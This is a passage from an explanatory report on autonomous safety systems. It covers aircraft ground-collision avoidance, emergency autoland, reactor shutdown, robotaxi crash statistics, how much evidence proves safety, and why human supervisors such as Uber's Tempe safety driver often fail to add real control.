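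The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel will install the system, cites the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business as saying that the count had risen to at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by December 2026. These counts come from the laboratory and the company that developed the system, and each "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. The absence of crashes is better evidence. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no ground-collision accidents in more than eight years. The US Navy is also adopting it, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

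The Air Force approved the system after a joint programme with NASA that included 103 test flights. The Air Force also flies the aircraft and investigates the accidents, so it is largely accountable to itself. Civil regulators would require more than the Air Force did before approving the system.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), an FAA-sponsored study, sets out how to approve a version for light aircraft. The pilot would have to be able to disconnect it, and its commands would have to pass through the aircraft's ordinary autopilot, which makes only normal manoeuvres, so that faulty collision software could not cause violent ones. The study's experimental version flew 53 times. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of fatal accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

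### An aircraft that lands without its pilot

In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure over the United States and flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive before it crashed. All six people on board died. The accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. A passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot stops responding, or if the cabin loses pressure and nobody takes over after an automatic descent.

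Autoland makes more decisions than the other machines described here. It chooses an airport based on the runway, wind and weather, then plans a route, lands, brakes and may shut down the engines. A recorded voice announces the plan by radio. Before Autoland, an untrained passenger had to try to land with instructions from the ground.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists serious limitations. The system cannot detect other aircraft or give way to them, and it will land even if the runway is obstructed. Air traffic controllers cannot redirect it. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system waits 25 seconds after its first distress call so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

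Anyone at the controls can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot's disconnect button. But if the only pilot is unconscious and none of the passengers can fly, no one on board can safely take over while Autoland brings the aircraft to a stop, which could take 20 minutes or more.

The FAA approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020 on the assumption that the pilot was incapacitated. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, described this to The Air Current as a "post-catastrophic" event. Without Autoland, the people on board would probably die, so regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability than they demand of airliners' automatic landing systems, which need two or three copies of critical equipment. LeClair and colleagues rely on the same reasoning for ground collision avoidance. More than 1,700 aircraft had Autoland by the end of 2025, according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland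 Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

Garmin's Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The system engaged automatically, announced "pilot incapacitation" and landed the plane safely near Denver. But AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reported that neither of the two pilots was incapacitated. They had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on because of the cloud, ice and mountains. Their company said they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

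The landing therefore shows that the equipment works outside tests, but someone could have intervened throughout. In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about how to judge it. Joe Casey refuses to call it a "save" because he expects that the pilots would have landed safely without Autoland. Deanna Casey would probably have switched the system off herself but defends the crew's right to decide. Joe Casey also estimates, very roughly, that aircraft with Autoland had flown 250,000 hours by then with one activation. A single landing is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

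It is also unclear who would have been held responsible for a crash. According to The Air Current, investigators would almost certainly have faulted the pilots, even if they lacked the information to supervise the system. For example, the aircraft's manual did not tell them that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. Garmin and the FAA had thought less about conscious pilots because they had assumed there would be none. If the pilots had been unconscious, nobody could have blamed them, and investigators would have questioned Garmin, the aircraft's operator and the regulator instead.

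### The reactor's first half hour

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures quantities such as power, pressure and coolant flow. Many plants have four sensors for each quantity, and the system shuts the reactor down if any two of the four readings pass the limit. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop into the core within a few seconds if the system cuts the current or the power fails.

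Nuclear reactors have had automatic shutdown since the first one, in 1942. Modern designs also automate the steps that follow, such as starting emergency cooling. International design rules require enough automation that nobody needs to act for a justified period after an accident begins. British regulators typically expect 30 minutes. Operators are free to act during this time, but the safety case cannot count on their help.

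The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why reactor safety systems are trusted to act alone. The reactor shut itself down within about eight seconds, and emergency pumps started two minutes later. The operators misread what was happening and throttled the pumps, and about half the core melted. Designers now try to prevent operators from overriding a safety system that is working correctly, while still letting them start it manually.

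Operators' power to shut a reactor down by hand matters because the automatic shutdown can fail. In February 1983 it failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey because two circuit breakers stuck, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators who checked the plant's records found that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment.

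A nuclear reactor is not safe just because it has shut down. The reactors running at Fukushima in Japan shut down automatically when the 2011 earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. After the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, three cores melted. Regulators license each plant and can close it, and most countries with nuclear power make the operator strictly liable for damage from an accident, even when a supplier caused the fault.

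### Which conditions are necessary?

Eight conditions could explain why people accept these machines. None of the machines meets all eight perfectly.

| Condition | Airbag | Metro | Rocket | F-16 | Autoland | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, well-understood task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less so | Yes |
| Person absent or too slow | Yes | Only for sudden hazards | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the pilot is unconscious | Often, at first |
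| Known failure modes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Safe fallback | No | Stop the train | Destroy the rocket over a cleared area | Switch itself off | Weak | Shut down, if cooling continues |
| Controlled surroundings | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Records for investigation | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party that answers and pays | Carmaker | Metro company | Launch company and state | Air Force | Unsettled | Plant operator |
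| Power to withdraw approval | Recall | Put drivers back | Suspend launches | Switch off the fleet's systems | Ban its use | Close the plant |

If any of the six machines was accepted without meeting a condition, that condition is unnecessary. Even if all six meet it, that doesn't prove it is necessary, because they might share it by coincidence. MCAS, which regulators approved and then grounded, is a useful contrast.

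A machine seems to need a narrow task before it can be trusted to act alone, because engineers can list the ways it may fail only if they can say what it is supposed to do. But a narrow task is not enough, since MCAS had a very narrow one. The list will also never be complete, as the broken wire in Yokohama shows. Engineers can reasonably be expected to know the main failures and to have arranged for each to leave people no worse off than they would have been without the machine. MCAS did not meet this standard, but the F-16's system does, by switching itself off when its data are doubtful.

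In all these cases, letting a person override the machine's decision would add little safety or would reduce it. For example, officials ended the flight of a healthy Electron rocket, and operators at Three Mile Island throttled pumps that were protecting the core. This can be true even when a person is present and able to act in time, as train drivers and range safety officers usually were.

Salem is only an apparent exception to this, because the operator there started a safe action that the machine had failed to start, rather than overriding a decision. A designer can therefore let people trigger the safe action but not block it. For example, a confused supervisor could do little harm with a link that only let them order Wednesday's drone to land.

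Whether a machine needs a safe fallback depends on whether the people it acts on are already in danger. An airbag cannot be reversed once it fires, and Autoland cannot abandon a bad landing, but both are acceptable because they act on people already in grave danger. A metro passenger was safe on the platform, so the train needs a fallback that keeps her safe. So does the drone, because the family under its route faces no danger until it takes off. The company therefore cannot cite Autoland's looser reliability standard to justify a parcel service.

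Most machines that act with no effective human control are rescue systems of this kind. The jet engine's digital controller is an exception, since it works throughout every flight. But its task is far narrower than flying the aircraft, and if the controller fails on a twin-engined aircraft, the pilot can continue on the other engine.

Controlled surroundings help a great deal but aren't necessary. Cars crash on open roads, but an airbag responds only to the movement of its own car. The F-16 can fly almost anywhere, but the mountains it must avoid are mapped and don't move. Autoland operates among moving traffic and requires everyone else to keep clear, which works for one emergency but would be intolerable for a hundred deliveries a day.

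Carmakers sold millions of airbags before most cars could record a crash, so records aren't necessary for acceptance either, but they are needed when someone has to explain a failure. Without them, the operator's quick reaction would have concealed the first fault at Salem.

Every one of these machines can behave in ways its makers did not expect, and people then need someone who must pay for the harm and someone who can stop it happening again. This is why an accountable party and the power to withdraw approval matter, although neither makes the first flight any safer. Takata's bankruptcy shows that naming an accountable party is not enough if it cannot pay. Autoland's pilots, operator and manufacturer could each blame the others, which is tolerable in a system that has landed one aircraft in an emergency but would not be in a routine service.

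### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

All six machines follow rules that engineers wrote. A critic could say that their record is no guide to software that learns from examples and works among pedestrians, tents and other aircraft. In a similar comparison by the National Research Council, experience usually determines how advanced autonomy behaves but never how advanced automation does. Advanced autonomy may also respond differently to identical inputs.

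The critic is right about reliability, because twelve rescued F-16s don't show that a neural network can recognise a wedding marquee. The network's makers would need their own evidence that it is safe enough. The US Air Force seems to see the difference too. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin have let a learned system fly missile-evasion manoeuvres in a modified F-16, but with pilots on board ready to take over.

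The conditions can still apply to learned systems when the reliability figures do not, because they concern how much the software may do, what happens when it fails, and who can stop its use. Regulators have already applied them to such systems. The eye test for diabetic retinopathy has a single task and works on photographs that clinic staff take, and its developer is accountable for its accuracy. Driverless taxis are a harder case because they work in open streets, but California could still withdraw its approval for freeways when Waymo's cars failed there.

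Flight termination also shows how fixed rules can contain behaviour that nobody can predict. The system checks the rocket's position and speed against a boundary, without needing to identify why the rocket has gone off course or rely on the computer steering it. An equally simple device, called a runtime monitor, could end the parcel drone's flight if learned software steered it out of its corridor.

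This works only for dangers that a simple device can measure. The drone's position, height and speed are easy to measure, but a boundary on a map does not show whether the field below is full of people. If the drone can recognise people only through the neural network that has just classified the field as clear, the fixed rules will let it land. The company can reduce that risk by fencing off its landing sites, much as metros put doors on their platforms, but then it could not deliver to any garden it cannot fence.

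## How much evidence would show that such a system is safe enough?

Suppose the drone company fences its landing sites, fits a runtime monitor and flies for a year without killing anyone. That is encouraging, but a fairly dangerous drone could also get through a year by luck. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how dangerous the drone could be, and shows why nobody can prove a very low failure rate by testing alone.

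### Three divided by the hours flown

If the drone has a constant average rate of λ fatal failures per flight hour, and one failure does not make another more likely, its chance of flying n hours without a fatal failure is e^(−λn).

The higher the rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is called the 95% upper bound:

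e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 hours without a fatal failure, the upper bound on the fatal failure rate is three per 10,000 hours, or about one every 3,300 hours. The drone may be far safer than that, but 10,000 hours are too few to prove it.

Aviation regulators set a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which they derived from the accident rate of the 1970s. Showing by flying that a system meets this target would take 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or three billion, hours without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, adding more than 100 years.

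Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have taken twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

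The formula also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test conditions represent those in service. Companies update their software every few weeks or months, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count. Test conditions are also often easier than those in service. If a marquee stands on the landing field once in 10,000 flights, even 100,000 flights will test the drone's response only about ten times. If it responds correctly all ten times, it could still have a failure rate of one in four in that situation.

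### What the robotaxi records show

Waymo has the longest driverless record on public roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. The human crash rates came from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

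Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fires in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fires in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

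The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three is a small number, and Waymo counts a crash in this row only if a police report confirms how serious it was. But even nine such crashes would be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report very minor crashes that human drivers rarely mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the crash descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate, and its rate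 of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures differ partly because they cover different types of crash. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark towards the busier neighbourhoods where its taxis spend most of their time. This adjustment is reasonable, but the measured benefit clearly depends on such choices.

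The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers and, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out, many older cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo's advantage would be smaller against a careful driver in a new car, but it probably wouldn't disappear. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 90% fewer injury insurance claims than the newest human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

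Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have one death or none about one time in five. Waymo said, when it had covered 170.7 million miles, that this was too few to test deaths separately. It also can't use the formula for a record with no failures, because a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but these comparisons count every crash a car is involved in. The large fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths will fall too, unless the few crashes these cars still have are unusually deadly.

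The record also covers only the conditions in which Waymo drove. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, not freeways, so it could not have been used to predict the mistakes in construction zones that led California to bar the cars from freeways in November 2026. The cities in the comparison get little snow. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

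Waymo's cars can also ask a remote worker for help in unusual situations, and the company says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The figures therefore describe software with some human help available, and are weaker evidence for a machine like Wednesday's drone, which must operate without it.

### A mistake shared by every car

In December 2025 an American regulator disclosed that Waymo was recalling its software because the cars could drive past stopped school buses (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, *Assured Autonomy*, 2025). American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, because a child may run across the road.

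When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, the next driver will probably still stop, but a software flaw may make every car running that version pass the bus in the same circumstances. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives this as a reason to judge safety by scale, since a whole fleet making the same unsafe choice does more harm than one bad driver. If each car in a fleet of 3,900 meets a stopped school bus once a fortnight, the fleet has about 280 chances a day to repeat the mistake.

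Crash statistics are a poor way to find such a flaw. Most cars that pass a stopped bus hit nobody, so the fleet's crash rate could stay low until a child stepped out. Safety engineers would learn more by counting encounters with stopped buses instead of miles driven. To show that the cars fail to stop for fewer than one bus in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Those encounters would have to vary in light, traffic and road layout, because passing the same bus on the same sunny street 3,000 times would be little more than one test.

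Shared software also lets one correction reach the whole fleet overnight, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver who passes school buses. A shared flaw is therefore most dangerous between its first appearance and its repair, and the length of that period depends on how quickly somebody notices the flaw.

### Simulation and proof

The 3/n formula is based only on the test record. Engineers usually know much more about a machine than how long it has run, and they can use that knowledge to reach conclusions that would take centuries to establish by driving alone.

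Simulation can create thousands of rare situations on demand. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated trips with Autoware Universe, a free driving program. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave it the exact position of every other road user, so these crashes came from poor planning rather than poor perception. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

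Simulation exposes bad systems very well but is much less useful for certifying excellent ones, because it includes only the hazards that someone put into it. Real equipment also behaves differently from simulated equipment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation. Tests on a physical version revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in the simulation.

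Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software always follows a rule. Suppose the drone's decisions depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the battery is low or the site is clear. That makes about a million combinations. No company could test them all in flight, but a computer can check each one and confirm that the software never commands a landing on a site it has classified as blocked. If the model of the software is accurate, the result holds for every combination, including those that would occur once in a billion flights.

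The proof does not show that the classification is right. If the camera's neural network mistakes a white marquee for snow, the drone will follow its rules correctly and land on the people inside. "The field is clear" has no mathematical definition that a proof could use, and large neural networks are also hard to verify because they have too many possible inputs. Developers can get more from formal verification by keeping the decisions in explicit rules and using machine learning only to recognise objects. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the trade-off between explicit rules, which are easier to inspect and verify, and learned systems, which cope better with large and complicated problems.

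This separation also helps an investigator. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators sometimes need to know why a machine acted as well as what it did. A car may speed because it has stored the wrong speed limit, or because its software has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, but each needs a different correction.

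### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Someone has to combine the flight records, simulations and proofs into a judgement. A safety case does this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After the accident in the car park, part of the drone's safety case might read:

- **Claim:** if the drone loses its satellite signal, it lands inside a fenced site.
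- **Argument:** it is never more than two minutes from a site, its estimated position drifts by less than five metres in that time, and every site has a ten-metre margin.
- **Evidence:** a check of every route on the map, and 500 test flights in which the drift never exceeded five metres.

A reviewer can easily see which claims to challenge. She could ask whether any of the 500 flights were in strong wind. She could also apply the 3/n formula, which shows that the drift might still exceed five metres once in about 170 flights. That may be acceptable, because the satellite signal rarely fails and the margin is twice as wide as the permitted drift. She can weigh these facts together using the safety case, but she couldn't do so from a total of accident-free hours.

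A safety case also has to state its assumptions. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a workshop report that predates Dai and colleagues' work of the same title, stresses that such an argument is useful only in its intended context and should adapt as that context changes. If the company extends its route over a school, it has to show that the old argument still holds there.

Critics object that a safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

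The history of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod supports her. In 2006 one of these patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

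This is a good reason to change how companies prepare safety cases, but not to abandon them. Without a safety case, the same optimistic engineers would make the same judgement, and outsiders would have less to criticise. A regulator could require the company to state in advance which results would count against a claim, as the developers of the diabetic eye test did when they set their minimum accuracy before the trial. It could also pay independent engineers to find flaws in the argument. Waymo uses a safety case to explain why it considers each release free of "unreasonable risk". It matters who reviews that argument, because the phrase leaves a lot of room for judgement.

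### Expanding in stages

The first real flights will test the system in ways nobody thought of, however good the safety case is. A regulator can limit the damage by letting the service grow slowly. After n hours without a fatal failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n per hour, so flying another n hours could plausibly cause three fatal failures. Flying only a tenth as many hours would reduce that figure to 0.3. A company that doubles its fleet every few months is therefore taking a much larger risk than its clean record suggests.

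Early stages can catch only gross faults. A car that completed California's 50,000 miles of driverless testing without a crash might still crash 60 times per million miles, compared with about four reportable crashes for human drivers. The requirement would easily expose software as bad as the simulated Autoware, which would crash about 200 times, but the mileage alone cannot show that a car drives as well as a person.

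Later stages are informative only if somebody collects the results. IIHS concluded that the current American system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable to keep reading every crash description by hand. A better system would also record near misses and broken rules. These are much more common than deaths, so a pattern such as illegally passing school buses would appear sooner.

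If a drone misreads its landing field during a flight, a runtime monitor will miss the mistake unless it has a separate source of data about the field. A person supervising the drone might notice the mistake on the screen. No one supervises Wednesday's drone, so people learn about the mistake only after it lands, when it is too late to protect this family, though they can still protect the next one.

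### Four standards of "safe enough"

Evidence can show how safe a system probably is, but people still have to decide how safe it must be.

| Standard | What the company has to show | What changes when no human can step in |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as crewed operation | Harm is no more frequent than with a pilot or driver | The machine has to make up for the accidents that people now prevent |
| Better than a careful human | Harm is rarer than with a sober, attentive person | Nobody can correct a mistake that such a person would not make |
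| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth | The company has to justify leaving out the human |
| An absolute target | The failure rate is below a fixed number | The machine has to reach the number without help |

The easiest standard to explain is that an autonomous system must be as safe as crewed operation. The International Maritime Organization chose this standard for autonomous ships, but it is easy to misapply. In aviation, accident reports describe pilots' errors in detail but seldom mention the faults that pilots corrected. A company that counts only the errors will conclude that removing the pilot makes flying safer. It needs to compare the total harm in crewed and autonomous operation instead.

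Britain's standard for self-driving cars is a careful and competent driver, which is hard to measure against. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can directly calculate the crash rate for that kind of driving. Waymo instead simulates how an alert driver would respond in particular traffic conflicts and compares that with its software's response. A fleet that drives past stopped school buses falls short of Britain's standard, however few crashes it has.

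"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. Since a court ruling in 1949, an employer has had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose full-time supervisors for the drones would cost £1 million a year and prevent one death every 50 years. That is £50 million per life, and British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the company could probably do without them. But if a simple radio link that can only order a drone to land would prevent the same death for £20,000 a year, the cost is £1 million per life, and the company should fit it. Of the four standards, only this one directly requires the company to consider whether the machine needs to be fully autonomous. Its weakness is that the company usually supplies the estimates and could make the link look expensive or useless.

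An absolute target protects people however badly humans perform the same job. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If 50 drones a day fly over the family's house, each flight can have at most about a one in 18 billion chance of killing a particular member of the family. Testing could never show this directly. But suppose the company has evidence from its parachutes and routes that only one crash in 10,000 would kill that person. It then has to show that fewer than one flight in 1.8 million ends in a crash, and about 5.5 million flights without a crash would be enough. Splitting the risk makes the target testable, provided the parachute does not fail for the same reason as the drone.

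A strict standard can lead to deaths if it delays a machine that is safer than people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, complains in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Dai and colleagues reply, in effect, that average performance is a weak guide when rare failures cause most of the harm.

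For robotaxis on city streets, Adkins has the better argument, because every month of delay leaves more of the driving to humans, who crash more often. That argument doesn't justify leaving a known flaw uncorrected, such as the one with school buses, since a company can fix it without withdrawing the whole fleet. The argument is much weaker for the parcel drone. Delay leads to more deaths only if the drone would replace something more dangerous, such as a delivery van, and even then the drone would protect people on the road by putting people under its route at risk.

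## Does a human supervisor really add control and accountability?

The drone company could avoid much of this argument by putting Tuesday's supervisor back in front of her screen. But people are often bad at watching a machine that almost always works, which is a different job from operating it. That casts doubt on the usual assumption of people who reject full autonomy, that she would make the flight safer and give the public someone to hold to account.

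### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for the operators doing them. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

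Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and she has to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

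The supervisor also needs to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for a fault until it no longer could.

Checking the machine's decisions is even harder. A computer can weigh more factors than a human supervisor and weigh them faster, so the supervisor cannot verify each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, but the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

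Bainbridge proposed several remedies, including alarms, regular simulator practice and machines that fail obviously. For a process that can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A drone company that cuts its training budget as its software improves is doing the opposite of what she suggested.

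### Attention, trust and the time to take over

In a classic study of attention, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank clock face and to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each of the next three half hours. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three in four double jumps after two hours, but a supervisor who misses one emergency in four is a weak safeguard.

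People also trust a machine's advice over better evidence, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. Later tests found the same tendency in professional flight crews.

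Training does not preserve every skill equally. In 2014 Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Those are the skills a supervisor needs most, because she seldom operates the controls herself.

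Even a willing supervisor needs time to take over. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of a car travelling at 70 miles per hour. Without an emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest travelled about 800 metres before taking over. Drivers took longer when they had been reading a magazine. Another simulator study found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over. A system that allows only the average takeover time will therefore give many drivers too little.

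*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined how two ways of sharing the steering in a partly automated car affected drivers. In a simulator, 24 drivers used automation that failed without warning on every automated run and steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the software steered together, and each could sense the other's force through the wheel. In the other, the driver could override the software by turning the wheel hard enough. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, whereas gentle guidance in the direction they wanted helped.

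The study is better evidence of how drivers intervene than of whether they stay alert, because the researchers had warned them to expect failures and each run lasted under two minutes. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. On real roads, attention is the bigger problem. In 2024 IIHS reported that 14 volunteers driving a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles triggered nearly 3,900 attention warnings. The volunteers learned to respond just enough to stop the warnings from escalating, then went back to what they were doing.

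### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Once it calculated that a crash was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and left the response to Vasquez, who was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

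Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking and relied on the backup driver, who did not prevent Herzberg's death. The automatic braking probably would have. Volvo later simulated the crash with it switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

Vasquez did have some control. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. The software had been driving for only 19 minutes, so the strain of long monitoring is a poor excuse. But the investigators also called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. They faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent it, supervising its drivers badly and assessing risks inadequately. Arizona's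 oversight of testing was also insufficient.

Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor said in court that Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash a matter of time.

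Authorities said Uber's safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone and looking down. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program on her work phone. If she was watching television, she deserved blame. But Uber gave her a job in which inattention was predictable, and convicting her does not change that job for the next driver. The court could sentence her because she was in the car, but the fuller account of the crash came from investigators who had examined the company.

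### Two orders over Überlingen

In Tempe the human did too little. Over Überlingen, in southern Germany, a human order defeated a machine that was working.

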